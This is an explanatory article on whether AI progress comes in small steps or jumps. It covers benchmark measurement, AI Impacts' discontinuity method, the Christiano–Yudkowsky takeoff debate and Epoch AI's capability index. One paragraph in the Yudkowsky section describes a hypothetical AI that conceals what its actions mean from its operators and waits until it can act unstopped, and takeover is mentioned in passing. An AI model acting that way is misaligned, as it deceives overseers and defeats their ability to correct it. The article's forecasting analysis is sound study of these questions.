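# Rapid and Incremental Progress in AI, and Whether Fast Progress Can Coexist with Gradual Deployment

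## What rapid, incremental and gradual mean when applied to AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly by some measures and slowly by others, and writers describe its pace with words whose meanings overlap. Progress is rapid when a lot changes per year. It is incremental when it consists of many small steps, which may add up to a lot or to very little. "Gradual" usually describes deployment, which means putting AI systems to real use. It can mean that a technology spreads slowly through an economy, or that a company opens a new system to a few groups of users at a time.

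People who disagree about the pace of AI progress are often looking at different evidence, so they can all be right. A researcher who follows test scores may see a new record every few months. An engineer at a search engine runs many experiments, most of which change the product very slightly. An economist who surveys firms may find that most of the firms' work has changed little.

### The systems and the tests

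A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, to reduce the error. The finished model can draft, translate and summarise text, and with further training it can answer questions or write software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system, which is the model together with the chat window, content filters and other software people need to use it. The report also distinguishes general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, from narrow AI, which does one or a few, such as ranking web search results.

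A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, products or advertisements a user sees. Large ones typically work in two stages. A fast, crude filter narrows a huge stock of items to a manageable set of candidates. A slower model then predicts the user's response to each candidate, such as a click, a purchase or minutes of viewing, and ranks them. A search ranking system similarly finds pages that match a user's query and orders them by how useful they are likely to be.

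A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, so that anyone can compare one system with another or this year's systems with last year's. An A/B test compares two versions of a product. The company randomly assigns users to version A or version B, runs both at the same time and compares what the two groups do, such as how many people click on a result or come back the next day. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change itself. The result holds for that product, those users and the weeks of the experiment.

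### Capability, product quality and use

A capability is what an AI system can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it. Benchmarks measure capabilities, but people often mistake them for measures of practical usefulness. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which reportedly scored among the top tenth of test takers on the bar exam. The exam relies heavily on knowledge of the law, which a language model retrieves well, and much less on the practical skills lawyers need. The score is therefore good evidence of a capability but weak evidence that a law firm would benefit from a product built on GPT-4.

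An average score also hides how failures are spread across tasks. A system that gets 90% of a benchmark right may fail one time in ten on every kind of task, or it may always succeed on nine kinds and always fail on the tenth. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a problem in economics. Users care about reliability on their own task, have trouble finding out how reliable the system is there, and may avoid a valuable tool for fear of a rare disaster. Better user training or a better-designed workflow can therefore make a product more useful without any change to the model. Much of a product also lies outside the model. Social media recommender systems run on increasingly general models, but the Knight essay estimates that the hand-written code around those models is on the order of a million lines.

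OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows that capability and product quality can improve by different amounts. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up to their essay, ChatGPT had already offered "thinking" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and the use of thinking models rose sharply. The release was a big change to the product, though it disappointed people who had expected a leap in capability.

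Adoption covers both whether a person or firm decides to use a technology and how deeply they then use it. Diffusion, the last stage of a process that starts with invention, is the technology's spread through an economy, including the reorganisation of work around it. A study cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The same study can therefore be cited as evidence that AI is spreading rapidly or slowly, depending on whether one counts users or hours of use.

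### The size of a step and the rate of change

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes to a product in a year, and each improves some measure of quality by 0.1%. If the gains multiply, the measure grows by a factor of 1.001 to the power of 1,000, or about 2.7. A field that stands still for ten years at a time and then doubles its performance in one step takes steps a thousand times as large, but its performance grows by an average factor of the tenth root of two, or about 7%, a year.

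If each step raises the level by a fraction *s*, then *n* steps in a year multiply the starting level by (1 + *s*)^*n*. The rate of progress therefore depends on the number of steps as well as their size.

| Size of each step | How often | Change per year | Factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 a year | × 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 0.1% | 69 a year | about 7% | about 2 |
| doubling | one every ten years | about 7% | 2 |
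| doubling | one a year | × 2 | 1,024 |

The top row assumes that the gains compound. If each change instead adds 0.1% of the original level, 1,000 changes only double the measure. If the gains do compound, but half of them disappear when engineers combine them or were never real, the factor is about 1.65. Many product measures also have a ceiling. A click rate, for example, cannot exceed 100%. A long list of successful experiments is therefore not enough to establish a growth rate.

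Debates about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to very large effects on the world, have had the same problem with terminology. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* records that participants shifted from describing progress as fast or slow to describing it as continuous or discontinuous. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* objects to the newer terms. It compares Paul Christiano, who expects frequent and fairly regular improvements, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leaves more room for rare, large insights. It points out that both describe a sequence of discrete steps, and that Christiano's only looks continuous because the steps are small and close together.

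### When a step counts as a jump

A jump is a single step worth several years of progress at the earlier rate. The research project AI Impacts calls jumps discontinuities. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of one by the years of past progress that the same improvement would have taken. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that equals people at almost all mental tasks.)

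AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years it puts progress ahead of the previous trend. In its example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts reports jumps of at least ten years and calls those of at least 100 years "large". In computer chess, it found a jump of a bit over five years in 2007, which is visible on a chart but well below the ten-year threshold.

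Jumps are measured against the earlier trend, so a large step need not be a jump. Once the field that doubles every ten years has established that trend, its next doubling arrives on schedule and has a jump size of about zero. Ten years' worth of progress is also larger when the trend is faster. It is a doubling at 7% a year, but an improvement of more than 20,000-fold at a factor of 2.7 a year. A field that already moves fast can therefore transform itself without a jump.

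Whether progress looks like a jump depends first on the measure used. AI Impacts lists several measures on which a new cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, might bring progress: cotton cleaned per minute in a perfect laboratory, cotton cleaned per worker per day in real use, the cost of the work, injuries to workers, and the number of gins in service. A new machine could raise the laboratory figure overnight while the number in service rises slowly for years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) counts ten events in history with a robust jump of more than a century's progress "in at least one interesting metric". That qualification matters because the project was looking for jumps and favoured measures that seemed likely to contain them.

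A scoring rule can make benchmark results jump even when the underlying ability improves gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains how. Let *Z* be a continuous score that rises a little with each larger model, and let τ be the level at which the benchmark counts a task as solved. The benchmark records 0 while *Z* is below τ and 1 once *Z* reaches it, so a gradual rise in *Z* appears as a sudden jump. Tasks with many parts have a similar effect. Suppose an answer has ten parts, all of which must be right, and errors in the parts are independent. As the success rate on each part rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%.

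Researchers disagree about how much the choice of metric explains "emergent" abilities, which seem to be missing in smaller language models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), claim that discontinuous metrics create the appearance of emergence and continuous metrics remove it. Du and colleagues tested that claim on two sets of multiple-choice questions in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and then with the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Performance still improved abruptly once the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and Wang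 examined thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Du and colleagues plotted performance against prediction error, but the pace of progress is measured over time. A change that is abrupt on their plot may still take years if developers reduce the error slowly.

Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the time scale. If developers release a better model every six months, a daily chart of the best score shows steps, while a chart with one point every two years is close to a line. The choice of the earlier period matters even more. In the example of the 600 units, if progress just before the jump had run at 20 units a year and the analyst took that stretch as the trend, the same 200 units would be worth ten years, and the jump would shrink from 95 years to five. AI Impacts leaves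 such choices to a researcher's judgment, and it generally starts a new trend after two unusually fast steps in a row. What looked like a jump at the time may therefore later look like the start of a faster rate.

### Two senses of gradual deployment

Bengio and colleagues define deployment as putting an AI system into operational use. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for organisations, uses the word more broadly. It concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment", and its definition includes the slow work that follows, in which firms discover uses, invest in whatever else the technology requires and reorganise production. Narayanan and Kapoor call that work diffusion, and their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that "deployment is not diffusion". Although they use different terms, both sources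 treat getting a tool into people's hands as the quick part.

Gradual deployment can mean slow diffusion, in which millions of people and firms each decide whether to adopt a technology, or staged release, in which one developer opens a model to successive groups or holds parts of it back. The developer can end a staged release in a day, but nobody can end slow diffusion that quickly. Staged release is also used outside AI. The music service Spotify, for example, was at first open by invitation only. An AI developer may have the further aim of learning how people misuse a model before everyone has it.

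Wide availability and heavy use can occur separately. ChatGPT's thinking models were available for most of a year with hardly any daily use, while a model available to only a few dozen firms could be heavily used at all of them within a week. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide contrasts chatbots with the internet in the 1990s, when people gained access slowly, as computers became cheaper and connections faster, and learned along the way. A new chatbot feature can reach hundreds of millions of users at once, so each of them has to decide straight away whether to use it. The guide suggests that this is why AI adoption feels so fast, but acknowledges that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster too.

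### Three questions for the evidence

Measuring how large the steps are requires data on single improvements, such as the results of individual A/B tests or the gap between one model and the next. Step size may differ between a search engine and a language model.

The speed of progress depends on how much the steps add up to over a given period. A series of benchmark scores can measure this for capabilities, but products and their use need other measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides of a talk based on the essay, Narayanan pairs methods with benchmarks, products with "uplift studies" (which compare people who have a tool with people who lack it), early adoption with surveys, and the later adaptation of firms and institutions with economic indicators.

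*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out two positions on how quickly AI would be adopted after AGI-level capabilities arrived. On the rapid view, competition would force firms and states to adopt it, and AI is already spreading fast by historical standards, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. On the slow view, regulatory approval, liability, organisational change and infrastructure would hold adoption back however capable the systems were. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the ChatGPT figure as evidence, because two months is too short for people to change how they do their jobs, and because the count had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. Their forecast of slow effects does not depend on slow progress in capabilities, so they told readers disappointed by GPT-5 that the release was no reason to adopt their view,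 and that they should not abandon it if a breakthrough came the next day.

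## Theoretical arguments on whether AI advances in small steps or jumps

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for small steps in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, because a worse version is easier to make. He also thinks the worse version would have almost as large an effect on the world. If a company could raise the money to train a system capable of taking over the world, he reasons, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it, and would have made enormous profits for those six months.

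Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. He expects a slow takeoff, but according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. He also concedes that nuclear weapons are a large exception to the rule that a slightly worse version of a technology comes first and matters nearly as much.

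### Why a "slow" takeoff would still be fast

At 3% growth a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts quotes, calls a takeoff "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries and "moderate" if it lasts months or years. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate by those definitions.

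*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can do anything people can, so total output is human output plus AI output. In this model, AI output triples every year. The table shows the results with human output held at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
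| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and ordinary growth in human output would supply the rest. The one-year doubling follows in year 5, so this economy passes Christiano's test, even though growth in year 1 was unremarkable. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was half of human output, and total output would have risen by only about half in the four years before. That economy fails the test, though someone living in it might struggle to distinguish it from the first.

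A model by Tom Davidson gives a similar picture. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and that clearly superhuman systems will follow within another year. Progress in his model is continuous throughout. Christiano and his opponents therefore disagree mainly about whether weaker AI will already have changed the world by the time the strongest systems arrive.

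### Yudkowsky's reply: precursors with little effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, accepts that every powerful system has precursors, but denies that the precursors must have had a comparable effect. He makes this argument in a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), which opens with his passage-by-passage reply to the 2018 post. An hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, meaning that its chain reaction could sustain itself, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. He also says that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas carried a tenth of its transactions a year earlier.

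Yudkowsky's main example is the human species. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that traits can change abruptly when nothing is optimising them. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so it should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced an ability that extended from making flint axes to nuclear engineering. Such changes therefore exist, he argues, and developers may find one. This is a good argument that a jump is possible, but it is little help in estimating how likely one is. Yudkowsky presents his more detailed stories as counterexamples to Christiano's reasoning, not as predictions.

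An AI's situation can also create a threshold, where a small difference in ability leads to a large difference in behavior. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. If it expects them to stop it, it has reason to wait and do nothing suspicious, whereas an AI that can hide everything has reason to act. The operators see no change until the second AI acts.

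Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a break in the trend. Christiano replies that individual programmers had set the records in Go until a large laboratory arrived, and he thinks that even then the jump was worth only a few years of progress. His best argument is that sudden large gains are rare where many well-funded teams compete, because those teams have already found the easy improvements. He expects investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before the most dangerous systems exist, which would make another jump like AlphaGo's unlikely. Yudkowsky objects that the decisive system could come from a neglected area, where one group spends a billion dollars before anyone else has spent a hundred million. Much of their disagreement depends on whether the decisive work will happen in a crowded area or a neglected one.

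### When each improvement triggers others

Yudkowsky also uses the nuclear pile in his argument about self-improvement. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky describes the key number for the pile as the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of further splits each split causes. Enrico Fermi's team built the pile in Chicago in 1942 from alternating layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1, the critical point, between layers 56 and 57, and the 57th layer took the pile past that point even though it was much like the others.

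The same arithmetic applies to AI if each improvement makes further improvements possible. Suppose that each one triggers *m* others on average. A single improvement then leads to *m* in the next round, *m*² in the round after that, and so on. For *m* below 1, the total, counting the first improvement, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*).

The same small increase in *m* has very different effects depending on where it starts. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total from 2 to 2.5, going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 5 to 10, and going from 0.9 to 1 removes the limit. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied by comparing multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. With the first, the total levels off at 1,000, while with the second it grows without limit.

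However, the formula leaves out time. At *m* = 1.001, each round is only 0.1% larger than the one before, so it takes about 690 rounds for their size to double. That happens almost at once if a round lasts a fraction of a second, as in a chain reaction, but takes nearly 58 years if a round of AI research lasts a month. A field could therefore cross the threshold long before anyone noticed. A jump requires *m* to rise well above 1 quickly, or the rounds to be very short.

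Christiano replies that if one system could improve itself beyond control in a day, then years earlier another system could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have done it first. His own scenario also ends in explosive growth. AI first doubles the productivity of the whole field of AI research, and each further doubling then takes less time, for example 12 months, then six, then three. If the times keep halving, they total less than 24 months however many doublings follow, so productivity could grow without limit within two years while still advancing in small steps.

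The example also holds *m* fixed, but *m* may fall as easy improvements run out. In a 2008 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement should either peter out or explode, because a gradual takeoff would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) still listed the returns on such reinvestment as an open question that had received little attention. The threshold example is mathematically sound, but nobody in the debate has a measured value of *m* for AI research.

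### What would count against Christiano or Yudkowsky

A one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it would refute Christiano's forecast, but that evidence might come too late to be useful. He offers an earlier sign, arguing that if a world-ending system can appear suddenly, products that earn $100 billion a year should appear suddenly too.

Yudkowsky does not accept that inference, because he expects regulation and institutional inertia to keep weaker AI from earning much. He points out that companies can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it. He mainly expects world output to stay on trend until an AI is strong enough to ignore such obstacles. A contributor to the discussion *Heretical Thoughts on AI* was persuaded by a similar argument from the economist Eli Dourado, and became more open to a discontinuous takeoff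 because AI might not change the economy much until it could take over the world. On this view, output would fail Christiano's test even if capability rose smoothly, because the test measures capability and adoption together.

Yudkowsky's position is harder to test in advance. It would look weaker if AI did a growing share of AI research for years and progress sped up steadily, without a runaway acceleration. He told Christiano that trillions of dollars of revenue and investment before the end sounded nearly ruled out by his model. He also said that if AI clearly caused world output to grow 10% in a year, that would look like the start of what Christiano had forecast.

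Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a nearer-term test of their disagreement in the revenue of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model. Christiano expected revenue to climb quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two. He suggested counting smooth exponential revenue growth as a win for Christiano and jumpier growth as a win for himself. Both saw problems with this test. Programmers might adopt the tool slowly, which would smooth revenue even if the model's ability jumped, so smooth revenue growth would be weak evidence of smooth progress in capability. Competition might also hold revenue well below the value that users received.

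### Hanson on the lumpiness of innovation

The economist Robin Hanson argues from the history of innovation in general. Innovation is "lumpy" if a few large advances account for most of its value. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he says that a large literature finds that most of the value usually lies in many small innovations instead. This affects whether one AI project could leave all the others behind. A team that finds one large advance may jump far ahead, but if progress consists of thousands of small improvements, rivals will find many of them too, and no team can keep a long lead through one idea.

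In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that academic progress is not lumpy in any field when measured by citations per paper. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, distinguishes his view from a related one by Eric Drexler, who expects general AI to take the form of many separate services. Drexler's argument is about the lumpiness of tasks, while Hanson's is about the lumpiness of innovations. Innovations could be lumpy even if tasks are not, since a single discovery might improve a thousand services at once.

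Hanson's argument gives a reasonable starting expectation, and anyone who forecasts a jump should have to explain why AI differs. But his summary of the literature allows for a few larger advances once in a while, and a forecast about takeoff may depend on those. In a separate forum exchange, Christiano guessed that about 10% of algorithmic progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps and the other 90% from fairly smooth improvement.

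Christiano's critics in that exchange compared AI to the replacement of horses by cars. Breeders made horses steadily faster, and a forecast based on their progress would have missed the car. Christiano answered that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one, improves faster and eventually overtakes it, so many bad cars came before the good ones. One critic replied that a method attracts little money while it is worse, which leaves room for very rapid improvement once investors switch to it. This point weakens both Hanson's argument and Christiano's, because a long record of small steps in the old method is little evidence about the new one.

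The strongest evidence against Hanson's view that AI advances in small steps would be a single discovery that put one developer years ahead and that its competitors could not soon match. Fast progress alone would not be enough, because it could still come in small steps. AI Impacts records that Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but that is a separate claim about speed.

### Lambert on friction in self-improvement

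Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, accepts that AI now helps to improve AI. In his 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that explosive progress would also require a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, a larger improvement with each generation, and no loss of efficiency as the process continues. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions and progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

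The first source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. For example, agents can run experiments to lower a model's prediction error, but a lower error does not guarantee a more useful model. The best researchers make many ideas work together and track many measures at once. Lambert estimates that the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

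A second source is the diminishing return from running more agents. One researcher can gain a lot from three or four of them, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a share *p* of a job can be divided among *n* workers and the rest must run in sequence, the job goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

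With *p* = 0.9, ten agents make the work 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast, but the speedup stays below ten times however many agents are added. Lambert's third friction is the supply of computing power. Experiments on the largest models cost so much that people will keep arguing over who gets the machines, and he doubts that any company will let AI agents alone control billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

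Amdahl's law can also support the other side. With unlimited agents, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*), the same formula as in the threshold example. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. If human judgment is the part that cannot be divided, the law implies that the speed-up is severely limited while people supply that judgment and can increase greatly once AI can supply it.

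A reader made a related objection to Lambert's earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (2025), which criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. The reader pointed out that the scenario already assumes research is messy. In the scenario, AI that fully automates programming speeds up AI research by a factor of about five, which the reader thought should be nearer three. The speed-up reaches a factor of 25 only when AI is better than people at the whole job of research, and the scenario assumes that getting from the first kind of AI to the second would take about five years of human work without AI help. Lambert and this reader mostly disagree about the size of the speed-ups and the length of that gap, and theory cannot settle either question.

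Lambert names some things to watch. In the 2025 essay, he expected the share of computing power used for research to fall relative to the share used to serve users. He reasoned that companies would put research first if it strongly reinforced itself, so a sustained rise in the research share would be evidence against his view. Other evidence against it would be AI systems that came up with a new approach to building AI, or thousands of agents that worked productively on one problem without people setting their tasks. Fast progress alone would not refute his view, because he thinks AI could become good enough to replace most remote workers without a takeoff.

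### Christiano's revenue prediction

Christiano later put numbers on the early part of his forecast in a forum comment. Replies to it already discuss GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. He guessed that "general and giant deep learning systems", a loosely defined category, would probably earn around $1 billion in 2023, perhaps much more. He also said revenue looked on track to reach $10 billion over the next two to three years, "if not faster".

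Revenue grew faster than that. OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to the Sherwood News report *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The company therefore passed $10 billion by the early end of Christiano's window.

Christiano also explained how such revenue figures should change people's estimates. On the slow view, AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, growth becomes explosive at some lower revenue, and Christiano spread the probability evenly over the six powers of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue of $1 billion without explosive growth rules out two of the six, or a third of the fast view's probability, which shifts the odds towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, two thirds are ruled out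 and the factor is 3. Someone who began with Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff would then put it at one in seven.

By the summer of 2026, revenue had probably reached that level. OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $40 billion, according to the Business Times (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026), and Anthropic's was above $65 billion, according to a single source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026).

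One respondent rejected Christiano's calculation. He argued that fast takeoff implies nothing about how much weaker AI will earn, just as conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. He added that it had long been obvious that AI would earn more than $1 billion, since translation alone was a $60 billion industry. Christiano asked where the revenue of weaker AI would stop growing, and why it could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. Both have a point, because the factor of 3 depends on a distribution that Christiano chose for his opponents, and opponents who name no distribution of their own cannot claim the revenue as evidence for their view.

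The revenue counts against the idea that AI would earn little until shortly before a takeoff, and against Yudkowsky's expectation that institutions would block most of the profit. It is weaker evidence against his central claim. In 2021 he said he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years later, AI was a big deal without being AGI, and he mentioned much better programming tools and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions. He also named programming as a lightly regulated field where he would more readily bet on a jump in income. The sales figures do not show whether a threshold in self-improvement lies ahead. World output has not yet doubled in four years, let alone in one, so Christiano's own test does not yet favor either man.

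## What benchmark records show about the speed and smoothness of progress

Benchmark scores are the most direct record of how AI capability has changed, but each benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress. Early models score near zero on a hard test, and a few years later the best models score near 100%, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. To get around this, the research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to its *Overview* of the index.

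### How the index works

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Many models have taken some of the same tests, and those overlaps reveal which tests are harder. Models that share no test can then go on the same scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability *C* has an expected score on a benchmark of

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

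where *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch AI estimates all three numbers from test scores alone, without using release dates or the computing power behind each model.

The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so ten points is half the distance between those two models. A score of 160 is therefore not "7% better" than 150. The scale has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, and a ten-point gain at high scores equals one at low scores only if the formula holds along the whole scale.

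### Records since GPT-4

The table below lists selected record scores. The last score, for GPT-6 Astra, comes from Epoch AI's page on that model. The others come from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026. An earlier edition of that data put GPT-4 at 125.8.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3 |
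| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 15 |

The record hardly moved for the first 15 months, shot up in the second half of 2024 and has since climbed at a fairly even pace.

The lead also changes more often than it used to. GPT-4 led for roughly a year, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Eleven more models set records between March 2025 and June 2026, eight of them from OpenAI. On average, each beat the previous record by 1.8 points, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. The margins of error for these models are mostly two to three points on either side, so the typical gain is smaller than the uncertainty in the score. The index therefore measures a year's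 progress much more reliably than the gain from one record to the next.

By November 2026 the best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. That score is in the upper half of the range the earlier trend implied for that month. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a change in statistical method on 4 November. GPT-5.2's score rose from 153.3 in the September data to 155 on the later page, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 150.0 to 152. Part of the six-point rise in the best score since GPT-6 Astra may therefore come from the change in method.

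Scores also depend on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, revised its index twice in the week after GPT-6 Astra's release. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 at the start of the week and by 57 to 55 after the first revision, and the two tied at 53 after the second.

### The largest step in the index

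The biggest gain from one record to the next came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview. These were the first reasoning models, the kind labeled "thinking" in ChatGPT. They scored 136.6 and 135.8, against a previous record of 130.0.

By AI Impacts' method for measuring jumps, o1-mini's gain of 6.6 points was a two-year jump, well short of the group's ten-year threshold. The record had been rising by 3 points a year since GPT-4, so the gain would have taken about 27 months at that pace, but it took three. At the later pace of 14 points a year, the same gain equals less than six months of progress.

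Even the two-year figure is uncertain, because the earlier pace depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which could plausibly be anywhere from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score was 122, the record had been rising by about 6 points a year, and the jump equals only ten months of progress at that pace.

The full o1 model added another six points three months later. Between June and December 2024 the record rose by 12.7 points, more than four years' progress at the earlier rate. Two such fast steps in a row are enough for AI Impacts to start a new trend, and the later scores support doing so here. Progress then slowed, but was still several times as fast as in 2023.

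Epoch AI describes the same pattern with two straight lines, one rising 14 points a year for reasoning models and one rising 6 for the rest. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

### How much progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether two lines describe the data best. It compared eight kinds of curve, from one straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. It did this for the ECI, for an index of mathematics tests, for METR's time horizon (explained below) and for WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

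On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. More frequent releases could make progress look faster than it was, so the researchers also filled in the days between records with a smooth line, and their conclusion held. However, several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the results do not establish a single growth rate.

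WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for much. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Those subjects are therefore well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for getting things right. Progress on skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

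The date of the change is uncertain too. An Epoch AI analysis of older data put the ECI's pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. That was five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning may not fully explain the change. Epoch AI also concedes that a real acceleration might be more gradual than a single break. The size of the speedup is less certain than the current pace, because estimates of the old pace range from 3 to 8 points a year, depending on which models and years they include, while estimates of the recent pace are 14 or 15.

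### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress in a unit that is easier to picture: the time a task takes a person. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and give the same tasks to a model. They then fit a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, though the model may need only minutes.

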